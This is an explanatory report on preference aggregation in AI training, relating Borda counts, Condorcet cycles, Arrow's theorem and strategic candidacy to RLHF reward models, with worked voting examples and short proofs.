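# Aggregating preferences when the optimizer generates the candidates

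## Voting with a fixed slate and voting on options a model writes

Preference aggregation combines many people's preferences into one collective decision. Social choice theory, the field that studies it, usually takes the options and the voters as given and asks which method of combining the votes is best. This approach suits elections fairly well, since officials print the ballots before the polls open. It is a poor fit for training AI language models, where people compare text the model has produced, a training algorithm adjusts the model based on their choices, and the adjusted model produces the text for later comparisons. The options people vote on are supplied by an optimizer, meaning any person or process that searches for options with a high score.

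In this report, a voter is anyone whose preferences count. A candidate is any option the method can select, such as a politician, a restaurant or a paragraph of text. The slate is the set of candidates that voters compare. A profile lists every voter's ranking of the slate, and a voting rule turns a profile into a winner or a collective ranking.

### Common voting rules on one profile

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* works through an example with 21 voters and four candidates.

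| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Plurality rule counts only first-place votes. A has eight, B seven, C six and D none, so A wins, although 13 of the 21 voters put A last.

The Borda count uses each voter's whole ranking. With four candidates, a first place earns three points, a second place two, a third place one and a last place none. B wins with 44 points, followed by C with 38, A with 24 and D with 20. A candidate's points also equal the total votes it would get in separate contests against each of the other three. B would get 44 of the 63 votes in its three contests, so the chance that a randomly drawn voter prefers B to a randomly drawn competitor is about 70%. Work on language models generally defines the Borda score as this probability.

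Instant-runoff voting, also known as the Hare rule or ranked-choice voting, removes the candidate with the fewest first places, transfers those ballots to the next remaining candidate on each, and repeats until someone holds a majority. D drops out first, then C. The six ballots that ranked C first go to B, who beats A by 13 to 8.

Head-to-head majority comparison produces yet another winner, C, which beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. A candidate that beats every other head-to-head is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in the eighteenth century that such a candidate should be elected. Jean-Charles de Borda favoured the candidate with the most points, and voting theorists still disagree about which of the two should win. The majority margin of one candidate over another is the share of voters who prefer the first minus the share who prefer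 the second. C's margin is 1/3 over D but only 1/21 over B.

B's victory under the Borda count depends on D, a candidate whom every voter ranks below B. Without D on the ballots, C wins with 24 points to B's 23 and A's 16, even though no voter has changed an opinion and voters still split 10 to 11 between B and C. A losing candidate whose presence changes who wins is called a spoiler. Plurality rule also has spoilers, and C is one here, because without C the same six ballots would go to B and A would lose.

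Head-to-head comparison is less exposed, since adding a candidate can't change the count between B and C. But the new candidate may beat C, and then there may be no Condorcet winner. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give a 23-voter profile without one. Four voters rank the candidates A > B > C, four A > C > B, nine B > C > A, four C > A > B, and two C > B > A. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. This is a majority cycle, and it arises even though each voter's ranking is consistent. On this profile, the Borda count elects C, instant-runoff voting elects A, and Ranked Pairs, which here discards the narrowest majority (A over B), elects B.

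### What Arrow's theorem holds fixed

Independence of irrelevant alternatives, the best-known condition in the field, is related to spoilers but concerns something slightly different. Kenneth Arrow stated it in 1951 as one of several requirements for a rule that produces collective rankings. In its modern form, it requires that if every voter ranks x against y the same way in two profiles over the same candidates, the collective ranking of x against y is also the same in both. Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no rule can meet this condition and also accept every possible profile, always return a ranking free of cycles, respect unanimous preferences, and avoid having a dictator, a voter whose strict preferences always prevail.

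A small example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) shows that the Borda count violates independence. One voter ranks four candidates A, B, C, D, and two voters rank them B, A, C, D. Candidates get four points for first place, three for second, two for third and one for last, so B leads A by 11 to 10. If the first voter moves B from second place to last, B falls to 9 points and A wins, even though all three voters still rank A and B against each other as before.

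Both profiles in that case contain the same four candidates. In Arrow's framework, the alternatives and the people are fixed first, and only the preferences vary. Removing a candidate is a separate operation, but Arrow helped to blur the difference by motivating his condition with a candidate who dies after the poll, which shrinks the slate without changing anyone's preferences. The framework does not cover elections that recur with new candidates each time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theorem is still relevant to them, because a rule that is unsatisfactory for one slate will presumably not become satisfactory when it is used for many.

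A guarantee like Arrow's holds for any preferences voters might have over a given slate, but it doesn't cover changes to the slate. It also doesn't specify who draws up the slate.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is how people's comparisons came to shape chatbots such as ChatGPT. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a basic recipe of three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect people's preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) document it in detail in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

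OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, then fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with these demonstrations. The resulting model produced several responses to each of about 33,000 further prompts, and the contractors ranked the responses. Developers commonly break such a ranking into pairs, so that each data point consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻.

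Next comes the reward model, a learned function r(x, y) that gives each response one score. The usual way to fit it rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one response to another a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Theoretical work often applies the formula to individuals. Person i, whose utility from a response is u(i, y), then prefers y to y′ with probability σ(η · (u(i, y) − u(i, y′))). The factor η is the choice sharpness: the larger it is, the more reliably a small difference in utility shows up in what the person chooses. Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the loss

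L = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))),

where the sum runs over all recorded comparisons. A comparison adds little to the loss when the preferred response already scores far higher, and a great deal when the scores are the wrong way round. Since every response gets a single number, the fitted scores always form a ranking. They cannot reproduce a majority cycle, even if the annotators' choices contain one.

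In the last step the language model becomes a policy, that is, a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. For InstructGPT this stage used some 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. Left alone, the algorithm might push the policy far from the text on which people expressed their preferences, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. The policy π is chosen to maximize

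the average over prompts and responses of r(x, y), minus λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the responses that π produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. The weight λ sets how heavily π is penalized for differing from π₀.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey published in June 2026, give the exact solution for the ideal case in which the policy can take any form:

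π₁(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The solution follows from a rearrangement. For a given prompt, the objective equals λ · log Z(x) minus λ times the divergence of π from π₁. The first term does not depend on π, so the best policy is the one that brings the divergence to zero, namely π₁ itself.

This formula has two consequences for voting. First, it multiplies by the starting model's probabilities, so a response that π₀ would practically never write becomes common only if its reward is enormous. Second, when λ is small, the exponential turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. Suppose the starting model writes two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 0.2, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means that about 55 people in 100 prefer the one with the higher reward. With λ = 1, the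 trained policy writes the two in the proportion 55 to 45, but with λ = 0.05 the proportion is about 98 to 2. A narrow majority thus becomes near-total dominance, and a gap of 0.2 caused by an error in the reward model would be amplified just as much.

RLHF is now only one of the methods used to train a model after its initial training. Lambert lists it alongside instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether, say, a mathematical answer is right, so nobody has to vote on it. Preferences matter most for style and other qualities that are hard to measure.

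### Annotators as voters, responses as candidates

In the language of social choice, the annotators are the voters. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a small, specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers, and they do not present these preferences as human values in general. The responses to a prompt are the candidates, and the few that annotators see together are the slate. Fitting the reward model serves as the voting rule, because it turns conflicting choices into one order. With unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score, that order is the Borda order. The outcome is a policy, which then answers prompts that no annotator has seen.

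Conitzer and colleagues also consider treating every setting of a network's parameters as a candidate, but reject the idea as intractable. The candidates could instead be all possible responses, or probability distributions over responses. Conitzer and colleagues see some appeal in distributions for controversial questions, since any single answer leaves out considerations that matter to one side.

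*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) gave an early account of how much this setting differs from classical voting. Classical theory assumes a fixed, finite set of alternatives, and often that each voter ranks all of them. In RLHF, the space of possible texts is infinite. Evaluators see samples from it, each evaluator judges only a few, and few evaluators judge any given text. A reward model also has to score any text, including text that did not exist when people voted, rather than just pick a winner as an election does. Dai and Fleisig therefore define a voting rule for this setting as a function that assigns a number to every point in a space of prompt-response pairs.

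Familiar voting conditions have to be restated for this setting. Unanimity ordinarily requires that if every voter prefers a to b, the rule ranks a above b. Dai and Fleisig's version also covers texts and voters absent from the training data. If everyone in the population prefers a to b by more than some amount ε, a's score must exceed b's by more than ε. They also separate two problems that RLHF merges: how to combine conflicting judgments and how to generalize from judged texts to new ones. They observed that RLHF researchers had worked almost exclusively on generalization.

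Their definitions still take the infinite space of texts as given, and their analysis does not treat the process that draws samples from it as a variable. Halpern and colleagues go further and describe the candidate space as generated and effectively unbounded. They name two features that classical theory misses. First, the reward model must generalize simultaneously to unseen responses, unseen prompts and people who were never asked. Second, the policy is what ultimately counts, and a reward model with good aggregation properties may still produce a policy without them.

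Generalizing to new text can be enough to make a reward model contradict a unanimous preference. The survey reports a theorem about reward models that compute their score as a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. For a broad class of loss functions, including the logistic loss above, there are slates on which every annotator prefers one response to another and the fitted model scores them the other way round. All the scores depend on the same few weights, so the fit may get a unanimous comparison wrong in order to match many others more closely. This would not happen if each response had its own free score, but then the model could not score new text. The theorem uses a simplified model, and it proves that such slates exist without estimating how common they are.

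Most of the theorems in the survey assume a fixed prompt and a fixed, finite set of responses. The main exception is work on near-copies, which examines how the scores change when a response is added. As of mid-2026, researchers had recognized the generated slate as a distinguishing feature of the problem, but much of the mathematics still assumed a fixed slate.

### Three ways an optimizer supplies the candidates

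In RLHF, annotators rank samples from the model being trained. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the cycle can repeat indefinitely, by collecting new comparisons on the current best policy and using them to train a new reward model and then a new policy. In practice, most of their comparisons came from the earlier, supervised models and only some from the reinforcement-learned ones. Systems that draft statements for groups work similarly. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) places them in generative social choice, which creates its alternatives, whereas older methods aggregate over predefined ones. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) notes that generative AI has access to a practically infinite set of statements, while a system such as the Habermas machine, an AI mediator that drafts group statements,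 uses a voting rule to choose among those it generates.

A voting rule with excellent properties on a fixed slate can only choose well among the responses the model wrote. If the model never writes the response that would have beaten all the others, no rule can elect it, and the Condorcet winner of the slate may be a mediocre text. The result can also depend on which other responses are on the slate. In the 21-voter profile, whether the Borda count elects B or C depends on whether the slate includes D. Repeating the process compounds these problems because the result of one round determines which texts are likely to appear in the next. Chooi and colleagues instead look for statements that satisfy a fairness condition relative to the entire infinite space of statements, using only samples of statements and voters.

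An optimizer can search for text that scores well on a prediction of how people would vote. The reinforcement learning step of RLHF does this. Conitzer and colleagues propose a search without this training step, in which the system generates many candidate responses to each prompt, simulates the ratings of many representative evaluators, and returns the winner of the simulated vote. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* describes a method that searches during writing and treats the choice of each next word or word fragment as a collective decision.

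A voting rule's guarantees apply to the preferences people hold, but the search uses estimates of those preferences. It reaches texts that nobody has compared, whose scores are extrapolated, and selects the ones with high scores. These include good responses and responses scored too high by mistake. Lambert calls the reward signal at best a proxy, and so regards over-optimization as a standing risk. Even with perfect estimates, when majority preferences form a cycle, the search can always find an option in the cycle that beats the current favourite. In the 23-voter profile, it would go from C to B, from B to A, and from A back to C.

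On a leaderboard, the candidates are whole models. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a platform where users compare anonymous responses from different models. A developer with several versions of a model can enter one, enter many, or test them privately and enter the version that did best. Even if users vote sincerely and the voting rule is sound, a developer with a stake in the result has chosen part of the slate.

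In the 21-voter profile, such a party, here a developer that owns both B and D, could win a Borda count by entering both models. If it enters only B against A and C, B loses to C by 23 points to 24. If it also enters D, which every voter considers worse than B, B beats C by 44 to 38. Arrow's independence condition does not describe this manoeuvre, because no voter's ranking has changed. Under head-to-head comparison, entering D would not help the developer, because C beats B by 11 votes to 10 and D by 14 to 7.

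## Reward learning as a Borda count over the model's own samples

A reward model fitted to pairwise choices ranks responses by their Borda scores, provided it has unlimited data and can give every response its own score. Each Borda score depends on how a response compares with the others shown to annotators, which usually come from the model in training. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, describe the standard procedure as drawing both answers in a pair from the fine-tuned starting model. The more often the model produces a response, the more that response counts as a competitor in the others' scores. In the 21-voter profile, adding D to the slate changed the Borda winner from C to B. In reward learning, the winner can also change when a response merely becomes more or less common among the samples.

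### The theorem and its proof

Fix one prompt. Let D be the comparison distribution, so that D(y) is the share of response y among the samples, and suppose the two members of each pair come independently from D. Write P(y ≻ z) for the share of people who prefer y to z, and count a response's comparison with itself as a tie, worth one half. The Borda score of y is then

B(y) = Σ_z D(z) · P(y ≻ z).

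With unlimited data, the logistic loss becomes an average over all pairs:

L(r) = −Σ_y Σ_z D(y) · D(z) · P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

**Theorem.** If r* minimizes this loss and gives a finite score to every response that D can produce, then r*(y) > r*(z) exactly when B(y) > B(z).

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Changing r(y) affects every comparison that involves y, and the derivative of the loss with respect to r(y) works out as

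D(y) · Σ_z D(z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)].

At a minimum this derivative is zero. Since D(y) is positive, the sum must be zero, which gives

B(y) = Σ_z D(z) · σ(r*(y) − r*(z)).

Now define f(t) = Σ_z D(z) · σ(t − r*(z)). Every term rises with t, so f is strictly increasing, and the last equation reads B(y) = f(r*(y)). The response with the higher Borda score must therefore have the higher reward, and the reverse. ∎

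In the equation before the last step, the left-hand side is the actual win rate of y against a random sample, and the right-hand side is the win rate that the reward model predicts. The fit makes the two equal for every response, but the predictions for individual pairs can be far off.

According to Halpern and colleagues, this equation appears in Zermelo's work of 1929. Bradley and Terry (1952) and Ford independently rediscovered it, and Daniels and Jech restated it. All of them assumed that the choices follow a Bradley-Terry model. Anderson and colleagues came closest to the modern theorem in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, then proved it for RLHF, where the choices come from people with different tastes and need not fit any Bradley-Terry model.

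Their version assumes infinite data, uniformly drawn pairs and a score for each alternative that can vary independently. It also adds a small penalty on squared scores, because the plain loss may have no minimum. If everyone prefers one response to all the others, raising its score always lowers the loss. Under uniform sampling, the penalty leaves the proof almost unchanged. If some responses are sampled more often than others, the same argument requires weighting each response's penalty by its sampling share.

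It also matters that the two responses in each pair are sampled independently. When some pairs are missing, the share of each response no longer determines the result. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) consider three groups of annotators, none of them a majority, who rank A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Most annotators then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the data compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C, the fitted scores put A first, even though most annotators prefer C to A. If the missing pair is A and B instead, the scores put B first.

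### Red, green and blue

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with five voters to show how RLHF can overrule a majority. Two voters rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the first choice of three of the five voters, so it beats both other colours head-to-head. In a Borda count, however, red wins with 7 points, while blue gets 6 and green gets 2. If green is removed, blue beats red by three votes to two.

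The sampling shares fill in what lies between those two cases. Everyone prefers red to green, 40% prefer red to blue, and 40% prefer green to blue. With sampling shares D(red), D(green) and D(blue), the Borda scores are

B(red) = 0.5 · D(red) + 1 · D(green) + 0.4 · D(blue),

B(blue) = 0.6 · D(red) + 0.6 · D(green) + 0.5 · D(blue).

Subtracting gives −0.1 · D(red) + 0.4 · D(green) − 0.1 · D(blue). Since the shares add up to one, this equals

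B(red) − B(blue) = 0.5 · D(green) − 0.1.

Red wins only if green makes up more than 20% of the samples. How the remaining samples divide between red and blue makes no difference. Each green sample raises red's score more than blue's, because red beats green unanimously and blue beats it only three to two.

Suppose the starting model writes the three colours equally often. With blue's reward fixed at 0, the fitted rewards are about 0.31 for red and −1.24 for green. The reward model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. It also predicts that 82% prefer red to green, but everyone does. These errors cancel, so red's average win rate against the other two colours is 70% in both the reward model's predictions and the population.

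Next, the policy trains on these rewards. The exact solution from the previous section multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/λ). With λ = 1, green falls from a third of the policy's output to 11%. This is below the 20% threshold, so blue wins if developers collect comparisons on the new policy's responses.

| | Starting model | After one round of training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of red | 33% | 51% |
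| Share of blue | 33% | 38% |
| Share of green | 33% | 11% |
| Borda score of red | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Borda score of blue | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Borda winner | red | blue |

A reward model fitted to the second set of comparisons puts blue about 0.19 above red, although no voter's preferences changed between the rounds. Red had been ahead because of its comparisons with green, which no voter likes best, and training reduced green's share of the output. With λ above about 2, green would have kept more than a fifth of the output and red would have stayed ahead. The reversal also requires developers to use fresh comparisons, because with the original data red stays first however long the policy trains.

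More generally, the gap between any two responses a and b is

B(a) − B(b) = Σ_z D(z) · [P(a ≻ z) − P(b ≻ z)].

A change in the samples can reverse the order of two responses, a and b, only if a does better than b against some responses and worse against others. This can't happen when there are only two kinds of response. If a share p of people prefer the first kind to the second, the gap between their scores is p − 1/2 whatever the mix of samples, so the kind that most people prefer always scores higher.

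The Borda count also preserves unanimous preferences, as long as each voter's preferences are transitive. If everyone prefers *a* to *b*, then anyone who prefers *b* to some *z* also prefers *a* to *z*, so *a* wins at least as many votes as *b* against every competitor. Therefore *a* outscores *b* under any comparison distribution in which both appear.

### What a Borda count rewards

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptance over deep support, so it tends to choose a compromise that few people strongly oppose. The usual objection is that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. In the colour example, red is nobody's last choice, while blue is the favourite of three voters and the last choice of two.

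In the ideal case, the exact solution increases the probability of the response with the highest Borda score by the largest factor, but the policy does not simply return that response.

Borda scores also don't reflect how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot guides students through college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which is slightly better for most users but very harmful to the minority who depend on the grant to afford college. If people instead reported numerical utilities and the model fitted them by least squares, it would learn the average utility, which reflects how much that minority loses.

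Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the equivalence also gives annotators a reason to misreport. In the colour example with equal shares, the three voters who want blue can get it by pretending to prefer green to red. Blue keeps its 6 points, green rises to 5 and red drops to 4.

### Majority labels and single labels

Blue wins if several people judge each pair and the data records only the majority's choice, as Xiao and colleagues propose. The reward model is still fitted as usual, but each P(y ≻ z) becomes 1 or 0, and a response's Borda score becomes the share of sampled competitors it beats by majority. If all responses are equally common, ranking by this score is Copeland's rule, which ranks candidates by the number of head-to-head contests they win. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems already reduce their labels this way and treat the minority's votes as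 noise.

Under majority labels, blue beats red and green, and red beats green. Blue's score now exceeds red's by half the combined share of red and blue, which is positive for any mix. Any Condorcet winner w on the slate likewise outscores every other response, because its score is 1 − D(w)/2 and a response that loses to it can score at most 1 − D(w). Because the labels in this example are all consistent with one ranking, the plain loss has no minimum, and a penalty or early stopping is needed to keep the scores finite.

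The protection disappears when majorities form a cycle. In the 23-voter profile from the previous section, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If each candidate makes up a third of the samples, majority labels produce a three-way tie. If B makes up 40% and the other two 30% each, A scores 0.55, B 0.50 and C 0.45. A wins because the candidate it beats is the most common. Majority labels also discard the margins, so A's 12 to 11 win over B counts as much as a unanimous one.

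Xiao and colleagues observe that usually at most one labeler judges each pair in a preference dataset, so every recorded preference is either 1 or 0. They prove that reward learning on such data gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner if there is one, and follows the complete majority ranking if that exists. They offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice despite violating many conditions of social choice theory.

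The proof concerns the Condorcet winner in the recorded labels, which may not be the winner in the population. Suppose each pair of colours gets one label, from a different randomly chosen voter. Red always beats green, red beats blue with probability 0.4, and blue beats green with probability 0.6. Blue is the population's Condorcet winner, but red is the recorded winner 40% of the time and blue only 36%. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle.

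Larger datasets do not clearly solve this problem. A real dataset may contain thousands of different red, green and blue texts, with each pair judged once. A reward model that distinguishes the colours will pool these judgments and recover the 60 to 40 split. It then ranks the colours by their ordinary Borda scores, so the result again depends on how common green is. Xiao and colleagues' explanation applies best when each response has its own score and the reward model does not generalize, but developers rely on reward models to generalize.

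### An early experiment with four responses

Asking people for their favourite among several responses introduces a different problem, because the learned reward can depend on how many of the responses come from each model. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 more informatively. When each query contained one response from each model and a large majority preferred GPT-4's, the learned reward correctly favoured GPT-4 on new test data. It favoured GPT-3.5 when each query contained one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

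The likely cause is a split vote. Suppose 70% of people want an informative answer and pick at random among the three GPT-4 responses. Each of those gets about 23% of the choices, and the single GPT-3.5 response gets 30%. The usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to longer lists makes the chance of choosing a response proportional to exp(r), so the GPT-3.5 response gets a reward about 0.25 higher than each GPT-4 response. In this simple model, the less popular style gets the higher reward whenever its supporters make up between a quarter and a half of the population.

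Xu and colleagues trace the error to an assumption called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which differs from Arrow's condition of the same name. It requires the ratio between two options' chances of being chosen to stay the same whatever else is available. Real choices violate this when several options are nearly equivalent. The same mix of responses does no harm in pairwise comparisons if there are only two kinds of answer, because the kind the majority prefers wins. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that the flaw is much less pronounced in the usual pairwise method. Near-copies can still distort pairwise rewards when there are more than two kinds of response.

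### Unanimity fails when responses share parameters

The analysis so far in this section assumes that each response's score can be set independently. Linear reward models instead compute every score as a weighted sum of the response's features, and they can contradict a unanimous preference, as noted in the previous section.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this using an example with six responses and two features. Three of the responses have feature values a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). If two thirds of the voters rank them a, b, c and one third rank them c, b, a, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the first feature a weight of about 0.47 and the second a weight of zero.

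Each response also has a close neighbour. For a tiny number ε and a δ between 0 and 1, a′ and b′ have ε less of the first feature than a and b respectively, while c′ has ε less of the first feature than c and δε more of the second. The larger group ranks the six responses a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, and the smaller group ranks them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. Everyone prefers c′ to c. But 12 of the 15 pairs compare responses that are far apart, and those pairs practically determine the weights. At weights near (0.47, 0), c′ scores below c because it has less of the first feature, and misordering two responses this close adds almost nothing to the loss.

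Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the original proof uses an incorrect parameter value, and that correcting it establishes the theorem. The published weights for the larger group, (1, 1), would rank c above c′. Weights of (1, 2/δ) give the stated ranking.

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the failure as competition between comparisons for influence over weights of limited size. Where voters disagree, the loss penalizes large score differences in either direction, which limits how large the weights can be. Within that limit, the comparisons that most influence the fit are those that are common or whose responses differ greatly in their features. A unanimous preference between two similar responses has very little influence.

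A more flexible reward model does not necessarily fix this. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail, with only three voters and two features, when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. They conjecture that the result extends to transformers of a fixed architecture, the kind of network behind language models. In their proofs, they construct by hand the slates on which unanimity fails for each class of reward models.

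### Attempts at repair

Majority labels help less with linear rewards than with free scores. Ge and colleagues show that fitting a linear reward to majority labels recovers the complete majority ranking whenever one exists and some choice of weights can produce it. But they prove that no rule for linear rewards can guarantee unanimity if it uses only the direction of each majority. Such a rule treats a unanimous preference the same as a bare majority, so it may violate the unanimous one when no weights can satisfy every majority.

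The alternative method fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it goes through the remaining responses in order of their Copeland scores and picks the first one that some set of weights could place there without contradicting any earlier choice or unanimous preference. It checks this by solving a series of small linear programs. The method respects unanimity and any majority ranking that some set of weights can produce, but it assumes that every voter ranks responses by a weighted sum of the same features.

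Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption. They add a correction to each response's linear score and search for the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible given any cycles. For example, if three responses a, b and c have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can rank them only a, b, c or c, b, a. With a weight of 1 and a correction of 1.001 for b, the scores become 0, 2.001 and 2, and the order is b, c, a.

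New text has no such correction, so Nasipuri and colleagues also developed a version that penalizes the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong, and they deploy only the linear part. On a dataset of real preferences about deliberation, this version produced 16% fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than the usual linear Bradley-Terry fit.

Hollender and Kraiczy change the data instead. They represent each comparison by the difference between the two responses' features and assume that these differences point equally often in every direction and all have the same length. Under these assumptions, if at least two voters have different tastes, a linear reward fitted with a suitable convex loss, including the Bradley-Terry loss, agrees with every unanimous preference, even between responses that nobody compared. This guarantee can fail if the lengths differ. Even when both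 assumptions hold, the reward can fail to follow the majority ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether following it is always desirable, since a tiny change in the sizes of two groups could then switch the whole reward from one group's view to the other's.

A policy's samples differ in some directions more often than in others. They cluster around the responses it tends to give, and training makes some of those responses more common. Developers can rescale the lengths of these differences within the loss, but covering the directions evenly may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. This repair therefore depends on controlling the distribution of comparisons, which also determines the choice between red and blue.

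The choice of features also affects which candidates the reward model can tell apart. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from features too coarse to separate responses that people judge differently, and the other from preferences that no single score can reproduce, such as majority cycles. Suppose two thirds of people prefer y₁ to y₂, two thirds prefer y₂ to y₃, and two thirds prefer y₃ to y₁. A model whose features merge y₁ and y₃ must give them the same score. Adding a feature that separates them exposes the full cycle, which the scores still cannot represent.

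In experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues found that the total avoidable loss was often lowest with a representation of intermediate size. If the scoring function applied to the features is unrestricted, adding features cannot raise the lowest loss achievable with unlimited data, because the function can ignore them. The increase at larger sizes must therefore come from limited data, the fitting procedure or restrictions on the scores.

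## Candidates who enter or withdraw to change the result

Strategic candidacy means entering or leaving a contest to change who wins. In the colour example, green never wins, but red wins when green is on the slate and blue wins when it isn't. If green were a politician who preferred blue to red, it could withdraw to make blue win.

Plurality voting is especially vulnerable to strategic entry and withdrawal. Suppose 45 voters rank the candidates A > B > C, 40 rank them B > C > A, and 15 rank them C > B > A. Against A alone, B wins by 55 votes to 45. If C also runs, it takes 15 of B's votes, and A wins with 45 to B's 40. Although C comes last, it has a reason to run if it prefers A to B, and to stay out if it prefers B to A. With all three running, B could also change the result by withdrawing, because its 40 voters would turn to C, which would then beat A by 55 to 45.

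*Strategic Candidacy Equilibria for Common Voting Rules* (Lang, Maudet and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from France. In 2017 the centrist François Bayrou withdrew from the presidential race and helped Emmanuel Macron reach the second round. In the 2024 legislative elections, strategic withdrawals kept more than 100 far-right candidates from winning.

A voting rule is candidate stable if, whatever the voters and candidates prefer, no potential candidate would prefer the result of being the only one to withdraw. Everyone running is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own choice. Plurality is not candidate stable, since in the example all three are content to run only if C prefers A to B and B prefers A to C.

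### The theorem of Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton

Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, proved that almost every other reasonable rule fails too. They start from a finite list of potential candidates and a rule that picks one winner from any set of them that might run. Ehlers and Weymark (2001), in *Candidate Stability and Nonbinary Social Choice*, set out the premises for the case in which no candidate votes:

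- There are at least three potential candidates and at least two voters.
- Voters may rank the candidates in any order, without ties. Each candidate also has a ranking, in which it comes first and the others may stand in any order.
- The winner depends only on how the voters rank the candidates who are running.
- If every voter ranks the same running candidate above all the other runners, that candidate wins (unanimity).
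- The rule is candidate stable.

**Theorem.** Under these premises, there is one voter whose favourite among the running candidates wins whenever at most one potential candidate does not run.

The conclusion does not extend to smaller slates, because candidate stability concerns only a single withdrawal from the full slate. The theorem shows that every non-dictatorial rule fails for some combination of preferences, but not how often such failures occur.

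The original proof is long, but Ehlers and Weymark found a shorter one. Suppose a losing candidate's withdrawal would change the winner from x to y. The loser has no vote, so its preference between x and y affects neither result. It may well prefer y, and would then gain by withdrawing. A candidate-stable rule prevents this, so the winner must stay the same when any loser withdraws.

When all candidates run, the rule never elects one if every voter prefers another. To see why, suppose every voter prefers x to y, but y wins. If a third candidate z withdraws, y still wins. Now suppose every voter moves z to the bottom of their ranking. This doesn't change the result without z, so when z returns, the winner must be y or z, since any other winner would also have won without z. Repeating this for each candidate other than x and y never makes x win. But every voter then ranks x first, so unanimity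 requires x to win, which is a contradiction. A similar argument covers slates with one candidate missing.

The last step is a version of Arrow's theorem that Grether and Plott published in 1982. When Arrow's conditions are restated for a rule that chooses from slates, one of them requires the winner on a large slate to keep winning on any smaller slate that includes it. The usual proofs need choices from small slates, such as pairs. Grether and Plott showed that the conditions still lead to a dictator when the rule has to handle only slates of at least a certain size. Setting that size at one less than the number of candidates gives the theorem.

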